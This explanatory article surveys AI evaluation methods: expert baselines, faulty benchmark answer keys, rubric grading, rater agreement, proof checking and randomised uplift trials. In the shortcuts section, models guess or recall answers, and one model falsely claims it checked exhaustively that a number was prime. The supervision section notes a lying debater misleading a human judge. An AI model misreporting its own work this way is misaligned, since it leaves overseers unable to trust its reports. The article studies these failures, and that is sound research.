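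These scores are low for experts, and the team suspects it could have obtained higher ones. Several participants made programming mistakes. A biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use specialized software or work by hand, but the test required a script. Participants also got no feedback between tasks, so they could not learn to spend more time checking their work. Liu and colleagues recommend letting people use their usual tools in future, even if the AI agents have different ones, because the fair comparison is between two ways of getting a job done. Handicapping the humans makes it too easy to conclude that a model has overtaken them.

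Specialty matters even more. Chen and colleagues had eight chemists, five of them faculty members, answer the same 600 questions. The chemists' scores averaged 73.3% and ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%. One professor, an organic and medicinal chemist with over 15 years of experience, also marked the questions outside his field.

| | Questions | Professor | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In his field | 340 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
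| Outside his field | 260 | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All | 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

The professor is far better than the model at his own kind of chemistry and far worse at other kinds, so which of them gets the higher overall score depends on the mix of questions. If *p* is the share of questions in his field, his expected score is 94.1*p* + 42.3(1 − *p*), and the model's is 70.6*p* + 84.6(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is about 0.64. In the actual test *p* was 0.57 and the model scored slightly higher, but with another 150 questions in his field the professor would have come out ahead.

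The professor himself decided which questions were in his field as he answered them. He may have been quicker to say a question was outside his field when he found it hard, which would exaggerate the split. He is also only one person. Still, the pattern is what one would expect given how scientists train.

A group of specialists can do much better than any of its members. On 99.7% of the questions, most of the eight chemists chose the answer in the key, because they tended to make different mistakes. "Expert level" on this one test could therefore mean 73% for an average chemist, 94% for a professor in his own field, or nearly 100% for a panel deciding by majority vote.

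Whom AI should be compared with depends on the threat model. To find out whether AI could replace the adviser a malicious novice lacks, researchers should compare it with specialists in their own narrow fields. SecureBio did this with virologists in a test on troubleshooting virology experiments. According to Cai, the 2024 model GPT-4o already matched the median virologist.

### When the answer key is wrong

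Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, suspected that models' physics scores on it were too low, because physicists who used the models in their work found them much more capable. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions and collected the 98 it never got credit for. Physics doctoral students then worked out what had gone wrong.

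In 86 cases, the question or its answer key was at fault. In four, the key and the model were both correct, but the automatic grader didn't recognise the model's answer. The model was wrong in only eight.

Some of the faults are simple arithmetic errors. One question involves the angles between four stars, as seen by two observers moving relative to each other, and asks for the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative. The answer key gives −√2, which is therefore impossible. The writer had the right formula but made a mistake in the last line, and the correct answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Other questions leave out essential information. In CritPt, another physics benchmark that the team checked, one question asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A specialist who always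 uses one convention may not notice that he has assumed it.

With 86 faulty questions, only 116 of the 202 have a sound question and a correct key. A solver that is always right would therefore score at most about

116 ÷ 202 = 57%,

unless it happened to give the answer in a faulty key. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47% on the original test. This looks like a poor mark out of 100 but is a good one out of 57. When Ansari and colleagues tested the model again on the 116 remaining questions, it averaged 79%.

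The model's score rose because questions that had counted against it were removed, not because it solved more problems. It got about 96 of 202 questions right before the correction and about 91 of 116 after it. A smaller benchmark on the physics of solids and other condensed matter gives cleaner evidence, because there the experts repaired all but one of the faulty questions instead of deleting them. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, fixed 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87% on almost the same set of questions, with the same grader.

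Specialists wrote the questions in both benchmarks, so hiring experts is not enough to get a reliable answer key. One cause of the errors is the way organisers select for difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed. If specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a model can solve 80% of the sound ones, the organisers discard the 760 sound questions it solves and keep the other 190. They also keep all 50 faulty questions, because a correct answer does not match a wrong key. Filtering alone therefore raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%, and better models would raise it further.

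Answer keys in other subjects have similar problems. FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Mathematics should have the most reliable answer keys of any subject because proofs can settle disputes that might last years in biology, but someone must have the time and skill to check the proofs.

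Errors in answer keys can lead safety researchers to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. If a capable model looks weak because a third of the questions are faulty, a developer may release it with fewer safeguards than it needs. Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model to score well on faulty questions may also teach it to give wrong answers.

### Checking only the questions that models miss

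Ansari's reviewers did not check the other 104 physics questions, because GPT-5.6-Sol had already received credit for them. This saved a lot of expert time, and questions that a strong model fails are a sensible place to look for mistakes. But a model can get credit on a faulty question. The question and its answer key may have been in the training data, or the model may reproduce the question writer's misconception. Sometimes a question has two defensible answers and the model happens to give the one in the key.

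In *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), bioengineers tested for this. Twenty-two research groups wrote the benchmark, which included 380 multiple-choice questions, and both the groups and a central team reviewed the questions. After testing 21 models, the organisers took the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. They shuffled the two sets together and sent them to specialists from 17 groups without saying which set each question came from.

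The specialists wanted to change or remove 16 of the 20 hardest questions. They blamed many of the models' failures on ambiguous wording, vague phrases such as "most effectively", or a second defensible answer, rather than on the knowledge required. They also wanted to change 5 of the 20 questions that every model had answered correctly. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for this 25% rate is wide, from about 9% to 49%, but the rate is unlikely to be negligible. Ye and colleagues withheld these 21 questions and reported results on the remaining 359, of which 340 had not been through this second check.

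Auditing only the questions a model got wrong also favours that model. The physics team removed faulty questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had lost marks. But a question with a wrong answer key stayed in the test if GPT-5.6-Sol's answer matched the key, and a rival that answered correctly still lost marks. The corrected scores are therefore better evidence that models in general are good at these problems than that one model is better than another.

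A remedy that takes little work is to check a random sample of the questions that the model gets right. If reviewers looked at 30 of the 104 and found three faulty ones, they could estimate that about ten of the 104 were faulty.

Reviewers can be wrong too. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 physics questions and disagreed about 24, which a third reviewer then decided. In 11 of the 24, they disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader. In the other 13, one reviewer thought the model had made a mistake and the other did not. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by AI, either of which could have swayed them. For CritPt and the condensed-matter benchmark, by contrast, the team asked specialists to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution.

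The main finding would hold even if all 24 disputed questions turned out to be sound. At least 62 of the 202 questions would still be faulty, and a perfect solver would score about 69%.

### Who pays for the questions and who sees them

OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI did not say so at launch. It disclosed the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and several mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known this.

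Critics complained that some contributors might have refused to help a company build more capable AI, but had not had the chance to decide. They also objected that OpenAI had announced a striking score on a test it had the answers to. Even a company that never trains a model on the problems can benefit from having them, for example by comparing several versions of a model and choosing the one that scores best.

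Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch would withhold a separate set of problems from OpenAI to verify results itself. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so Epoch's result doesn't prove cheating.

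Epoch's apology dealt with the first complaint as well as an apology could. Its separate set of problems answers the second complaint much better than the verbal promise does, because an outsider can't check whether a company has kept such a promise. But complete secrecy makes work for other researchers. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so Ansari and colleagues had to find specialists to solve the problems from scratch, and they ran out of suitable people after 56 of the 70 problems. A good compromise is to give the answer key to an independent auditor who does not build models.

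### After models pass the experts

Cai says that models have outperformed human experts on many biology tests and that many of the tests are nearly *saturated*, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. A saturated test can no longer rank the best models. For example, two of them had perfect scores on ABC-Bench's robot task, so their scores don't show which is better at programming robots.

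The test can still show how quickly a skill spreads to models that people can run on their own computers, where no company can monitor what they do. On the bioengineering questions, Ye and colleagues found that the best model available only through a company's servers scored 90%. GPT-oss-20B, which anyone can download and run on a good home computer, scored 85%, and that score may matter more for misuse.

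Developers can also use a saturated test to check a safeguard such as unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. If a model scored 95% before unlearning and still scores 95% afterward, the unlearning has failed. A test that the model could never pass would not show whether unlearning had worked.

The remaining mistakes are also informative if someone has checked the answer key. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong at least three times out of four after the corrections. Its answers often showed knowledge of the relevant physics but addressed a slightly different question, overlooked a case that the wording allowed, or applied a published result where its conditions did not hold. A novice relying on the model would be unlikely to catch these mistakes.

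A high score does not show that a model can do research. When the same team set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents did not fully solve any of them. A high score also does not show that a model would help a beginner, who has to know what to ask and then physically carry out the advice.

Cai wants a new generation of tests that go beyond human expert performance. The usual procedure relies on a specialist who knows the answer, so it is unclear who could write the answer key for such tests. One alternative is to carry out the model's instructions and see if they work. Liu and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a routine DNA assembly. They gave a model, o4-mini-high, the instructions from a commercial kit and photographs of a laboratory robot, and asked it to write the robot's program. A human assistant passed error messages back to the model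 until the program ran, but did not correct the code. The team repeated the experiment three times and sequenced the DNA, which had assembled correctly every time.

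## Grading open answers with physicians and mathematicians

An answer key works when a question has one right answer that a program can recognise. Questions about a patient's health seldom have one. Two doctors may word a good reply differently, and an accurate reply can still be dangerous if it doesn't tell a patient who needs an ambulance to call one. In mathematics, the final answer can be right even though the argument is wrong. In both fields, grading requires someone who knows the subject to read the whole answer.

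If a physician just gives each reply a mark out of ten, nobody else can tell what she rewarded. Researchers therefore ask specialists to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each carry points. Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks how much paracetamol to give. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. A paediatrician might write these four criteria and apply them to two replies, one long and friendly, the other only two sentences:

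| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to have a doctor see the baby now | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains that the fever could mean a serious infection | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists other warning signs | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | 18 available | 0 | 15 |

The short reply scores much higher because the points are weighted by the danger to the baby. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians also set the weights by clinical importance and the harm an error could do, regardless of the expected length of a reply. They merged or split overlapping criteria so that no medical claim earned points twice. They also matched their wording to the evidence, because a test result that suggests a disease does not always confirm it. Independent reviewers settled disputes over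 criteria, and any physician with a direct conflict of interest stayed out of the final decision.

Adding up points can let many small merits cancel a dangerous mistake. If the paediatrician added six more criteria worth 3 points each, for things like a kind tone and advice on using a thermometer, the long reply could score 18 out of 36. A reader who saw only "50%" would not know that the reply had told a mother to wait, so researchers should report scores on the critical criteria separately.

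A rubric also needs to be tested before use. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians compared three to five AI-written notes on the same consultation, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. An AI grader used the rubric to score the notes several times. The rubric passed only if the worst note's highest score was below the best note's lowest, so if the best note scored 70, 75 and 80, the worst had to score under 70 every time. This catches rubrics that miss what their writer cares about. But the same clinician picks the notes and writes the rubric, so passing doesn't show that another clinician would agree. The test is also easy, because the best and worst notes should be the easiest to tell apart.

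### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, in May 2025. A language model generated most of the conversations from physicians' specifications, according to *Medmarks* (2026), and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics. The model under test replies to the user's last message. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in total, and each is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) later used the rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries and found a median of 12 criteria per summary. About 30% of the criteria described something the reply should avoid.

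Physicians can't mark every new model against so many criteria, so GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, does the marking. To check its marking, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 of the physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. These judgements covered 34 *consensus criteria* for critical behaviour, such as sending people to emergency care, which several physicians had validated.

OpenAI compared the grader with the physicians using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is high only if physicians agree with most of the grader's "met" verdicts and the grader agrees with most of theirs. Averaging the two scores penalizes a grader that always gives the more common verdict. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so a program that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about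 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

HealthBench's automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 55% to 75% for both kinds of agreement. The paper also reports that physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which were graded by only two physicians.

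Those results came from OpenAI's own physicians and data. *Does the Citation Matter?* reran the grader on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, which confirms OpenAI's calculation but relies on the same physicians' verdicts. The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. In the rubrics the paper used, 85% of the criteria were each specific to a single conversation, and how well GPT-4.1 applies those is less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4.1 and another of its models had outscored physicians on HealthBench, but GPT-4.1 had graded its own answers.

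A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may still make different mistakes. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on chatbot conversations with those of clinicians. They disagreed most often when clinicians rated something as best practice and GPT-4o rated it as having a high potential for harm. GPT-4o's verdicts barely changed when it repeated the task (reliability was 0.98), so running it again would not have revealed the problem.

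Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the cause of the physicians' disagreements. Physicians split on 28% of cases in which the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They split on 13.4% of cases in which the medical question had no settled answer, so real medical uncertainty made almost no difference. Differences in how strict the physicians were were not the main reason either, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Whoever writes the conversations could reduce disagreement a little by including the patient's age, medicines and symptoms, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause.

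### Agreement and chance

Two graders who guess will still agree sometimes. They will agree often if one verdict is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two clinicians each grade the same 100 replies, each calls 70 of them safe, and they agree on 80:

| | Second clinician: safe | Second clinician: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: safe | 60 | 10 |
| First clinician: unsafe | 10 | 20 |

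If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "safe" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of replies and "unsafe" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would therefore agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

The clinicians' kappa was about 0.5, halfway between the level of agreement expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1).

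If each clinician had instead called 90 of the 100 replies safe and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be about −0.11. Each would have flagged ten replies as unsafe, but never the same one, so all 80 agreements would be on replies they both called safe.

The difference is just as large in real data. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), Chinese physicians looked for errors in medical reasoning and agreed on 85% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI grader with two experts on whether a simulated counsellor's behaviour was harmful. Agreement was between 78% and 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39 because one verdict was much more common than the other. The researchers called this strong alignment. The grader found over 90% of the dialogues the experts considered harmful, but it probably raised many false alarms too. Applied roughly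 to HealthBench's physicians, the formula gives a kappa of about 0.36.

### Replies to people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped over the preceding months, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies or advised on the general approach, and others rated the safety of replies from different models.

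Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests comparing the new model with the previous version of GPT-5. The last column below shows the reductions in undesired replies, calculated from the compliance rates in those tests.

| Subject | Reduction according to clinicians | Reduction according to automated tests |
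|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 94% |

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement in all three areas. The comparison is imperfect, because the older models and probably the conversations were different. Another likely reason is that OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies and uses them both to train the model and to measure its progress. A model trained to follow a guide will do well when a program grades it against that guide, but a psychiatrist may notice something the guide leaves out.

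All these results come solely from the developer, OpenAI, which chose the conversations, recruited the clinicians and defined an undesired reply. It reported that the clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, which it called fair reliability. The announcement gives only this percentage, not kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and depends on how common each verdict was. If the clinicians approved of half the replies, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved of 80%, it would be between 0.09, which is close to chance, and 0.28.

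In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, outside researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages that showed signs of psychosis and 79 similar messages that did not. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. All three versions often replied inappropriately or only partly appropriately to the psychotic messages, according to JAMA Network's release on the study. When two raters were one step apart on the three-point scale, the researchers used the milder rating. This favored ChatGPT, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss. But the researchers ran their test in late August 2025, so it doesn't cover the model update of 3 October that OpenAI recorded in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

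Tests of later models support OpenAI's claim that its newer models handle delusions better than GPT-4o. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions at a rate of 1.2%, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o. 404 Media describes a test with conversations of up to 116 turns, in which GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 was among the safer ones. These results don't confirm the size of the improvement in October 2025, because they concern later models and different conversations.

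Smith, Grana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluations of ChatGPT models for clinical applications in psychiatry*, tested ChatGPT models on the 147 psychiatric conversations in HealthBench. Scores rose from 0.15 for GPT-3.5 to 0.59 for o3, a 2025 model, but recent models did not improve significantly at following instructions or taking account of context. The researchers are independent of OpenAI, but they relied on conversations and rubrics from OpenAI's benchmark.

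### What disagreement does to a safety claim

More specialists and a careful rubric do not always produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to invented mental-health messages. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm.

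The team measured how much the psychiatrists agreed using the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder.

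The raters agreed least on whether a reply made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2. She said in an interview that she gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. She gave a 2 to 96% of the replies he rated 4, and averaging those ratings gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

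There were only three psychiatrists, and their ratings differed from the mean by about half a point on average, so they disagreed less than the correlations suggest. When most replies get similar ratings, even small differences of opinion produce a low correlation. But the dispute about reminders is a substantive disagreement that adding more raters would not resolve. OpenAI's physicians may have avoided such disputes in HealthBench because they answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria. With that method, whoever writes the criteria has to decide the disputed point. If they include "reminds the user that it is an AI", they adopt the stricter psychiatrist's view before anyone grades a reply.

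Clearer criteria can also produce agreement among people who lack clinical expertise. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), such raters agreed well when they applied criteria that clinicians had helped design for judging replies to people with psychosis. The researchers left testing the criteria with expert raters to future work. Agreement shows that people understand a criterion in the same way, but not that it is the right criterion.

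A safety claim therefore depends on how the researchers handle disagreement between graders. In the example with two clinicians, 20 of the 100 replies were unsafe according to both, and 40 according to at least one. A company could use the same grades to claim that its model was safe 80% or 60% of the time. It should choose the rule for handling disagreement before seeing the grades and publish both figures.

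Claims that one model is safer than another are more reliable, provided that the same clinicians grade both without knowing which is which, because a strict clinician is then strict with both. This protection fails if the models differ on something the clinicians disagree about. If a company added a reminder to every reply that the user is talking to an AI, the stricter psychiatrist's ratings would rise and the other's might not change. The average would go up, but the psychiatrists would still disagree about whether users were any safer. Finding out what people do after reading the replies would take a trial with patients.

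### When the grader may know less than the model

Psychiatrists can read a reply easily even when they disagree about whether it is good, but a specialist may need days to follow a difficult mathematical argument, so graders may be tempted to check only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) investigated what graders miss by doing so. They collected three leading models' solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and looked for *shortcuts*, in which a model guesses, searches for or remembers an answer instead of deriving it as the problem requires.

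Specialists with doctorates in the relevant subject read 300 solutions without knowing which ones an AI auditor had flagged as suspicious. They judged 35% of all the solutions, and 46% of the mathematics solutions, to be shortcuts. The researchers had deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, so these figures don't show how often models take shortcuts in general.

Researchers can correct for this. Suppose the auditor flags 30% of all solutions, and specialists find shortcuts in 80% of the flagged ones and 20% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. Using their own figures, Ren and colleagues estimated rates of about 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry for the three models on these problems. Only one specialist judged each solution, so nobody can calculate a kappa for the specialists or say how often a second one would have disagreed.

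Some shortcuts matter more than others. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until it found six that worked. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so if the six primes multiply to the given number, the answer must be right.

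In another case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that this fitted, and stopped without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). The answer was correct, but the model had not ruled out the alternatives. A user who relied on the same method for another compound could get a wrong answer that looked equally convincing.

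Ren and colleagues then tried to automate the specialists' work with a panel of three AI models, none of which could vote on its own solutions. The panel agreed with the specialists 75% of the time (a kappa of about 0.45). It missed 39% of the shortcuts that specialists had found, and did worst in chemistry, where spotting a shortcut often meant calculating the properties of rival compounds. In one mathematical solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An earlier AI auditor had accepted this, but the specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

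When the strictest instructions told the models not to take shortcuts and let them admit that they couldn't solve a problem, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost correct answers had lacked proper support. The instructions also made the models give up on some problems they could have solved.

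### Letting a machine check the proof

A specialist doesn't have to read every step of an argument that a computer can check. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which a person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. One model in the study by Ren and colleagues stated a formula for the longest route through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle after checking it for only 4, 6 and 8 points. Lean would not accept those three cases as a proof of the formula.

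Lean's kernel can check a proof that no person has followed, even one written by an untrusted model, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one mathematicians wanted. Suppose someone means to prove a fact about a family of shapes but accidentally writes conditions that no shape can meet. Any claim about such shapes is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, although that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

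On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Having two referees spend a week each on every manuscript would take about 30 person-years. Lean can remove much of this work, but people must still check what each theorem states, whether it is new and whether it matters. They would also like to understand why it is true, and a long formal proof may not help with that.

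Nine days later, the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians deal with AI. According to NDTV (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million, and Anthropic's share includes computing power and access to its Claude models. The foundation will award the money partly through an open call for proposals. It wants to fund workshops and other projects in which researchers evaluate AI-assisted results, learn the tools and develop shared standards.

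The programme has purposes besides refereeing, but if its $15 million were divided among the 722 manuscripts, each would get about $21,000, enough to pay for plenty of refereeing. Specialised areas would still have too few people able to referee. The companies that produce the results are also paying much of the cost of examining them. The foundation chooses the recipients, which gives mathematicians some independence, though they will still depend on the companies for models and computing power.

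### From proofs to supervision

Proof checking shows that people can supervise a system that knows more than they do when checking an answer is easier than finding it. The system has to supply evidence that a simple, trusted program can test, so nobody has to judge its honesty or intelligence. In the debate games that Irving and Askell tried, by contrast, a human judge misunderstood the question and believed the debater who was lying. Fatigue and persuasion don't affect the proof checker Lean, but a person can still misread the formal statement, just as the judge misunderstood the question.

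The analogy fails for most safety questions because nobody can state them formally. Whether "This reply will not harm a suicidal user" is true depends on who the user is, what he does next and what counts as harm. The three psychiatrists could not even agree on whether a chatbot should remind such a user that it is an AI. Rubric writers try to set down a standard, but they do so in ordinary language, and a reply can meet every criterion and still do harm they did not foresee. Some mathematicians hope to prove properties of AI systems themselves, which also requires an exact statement of what the system must do.

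Some parts of a medical reply have exact answers. A program can check whether a dose of paracetamol is right for a child's weight, or whether two medicines appear on a list of dangerous combinations. Clinicians would then have more time for the parts that need judgement, such as whether a frightened parent would understand that she has to leave for the hospital now.

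## Running randomised trials of people who use AI

Grading a chatbot's replies can't show whether a frightened parent will set off for the hospital, because that also depends on the parent. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested people and chatbots together in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance or stay at home. They randomly assigned each person either to consult a language model or to use any other source they liked.

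When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, which is all a benchmark would have done, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They were no better than people without the models at identifying conditions or deciding what to do.

Clinical researchers are used to this sort of disappointment, because many drugs that work in a dish don't help patients. They test whether a treatment works mainly through *randomised controlled trials*, which assign participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. In AI safety research, the treatment is usually access to an AI model, and the result is an estimate of uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence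 does not always show.

### What medicine supplies

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, wanted to know whether AI models would help beginners learn the skills needed to build a virus. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

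All participants worked on the same five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The organisers used only low-risk materials. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included items the tasks didn't require.

The *comparison group* shows what would have happened without AI. Cell culture relies so much on tacit knowledge that the team had expected it to be hard for beginners, but 69% of the people with AI models succeeded at it, as did 55% of the people with only the internet. The 69% figure alone would therefore overstate how much the models helped.

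*Random assignment* makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measures. If participants had picked their own group, the most able might have picked the AI models, and their success would have looked like uplift. This worry is realistic because people in the internet group who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture. An independent statistician assigned the groups at pre-announced times, using random numbers from a public source, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result.

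*Pre-registration* means publishing the main measure of success and the planned analysis before seeing the results. The team could have compared the groups on five tasks, on speed, on the number of attempts and on many intermediate steps. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons of a useless treatment, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Hong and colleagues therefore chose a single *primary endpoint* in advance, completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

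The researchers changed some details later. After the last session, they lowered the threshold for success at virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. The people who made this change did not know which group it favoured, which makes it less worrying.

The trial was partly *blinded*. Participants knew which group they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with codes and mixed the two groups' samples together. Other staff then measured them against fixed criteria. The analysts wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group.

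Medical statisticians also insist on analysing all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. In this trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. Excluding them could bias the results because using AI models might affect who gives up. For example, if the models' mistakes led the weakest participants to quit, the AI group would look more skilled than it was.

The decision affected the result for cell culture, which Hong and colleagues reported both ways. When they included everyone, the difference between the groups had a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This means a gap at least this large in favour of AI would arise about 6% of the time if the models made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, and the P value was 0.025.

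The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies, which presumably want their models to look safe. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. Pre-registration and blinding make it much harder for anyone to slant the results, though they don't remove a conflict of interest.

### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The table gives the success rates overall and for each task.

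| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but the researchers found no significant difference on the primary endpoint or on any single task when they included all participants. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where people with AI models succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

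Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far each person got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the last one of molecular cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because people can't reach a later step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead gets counted several times. Using a statistical model that allows for this, Hong and colleagues estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

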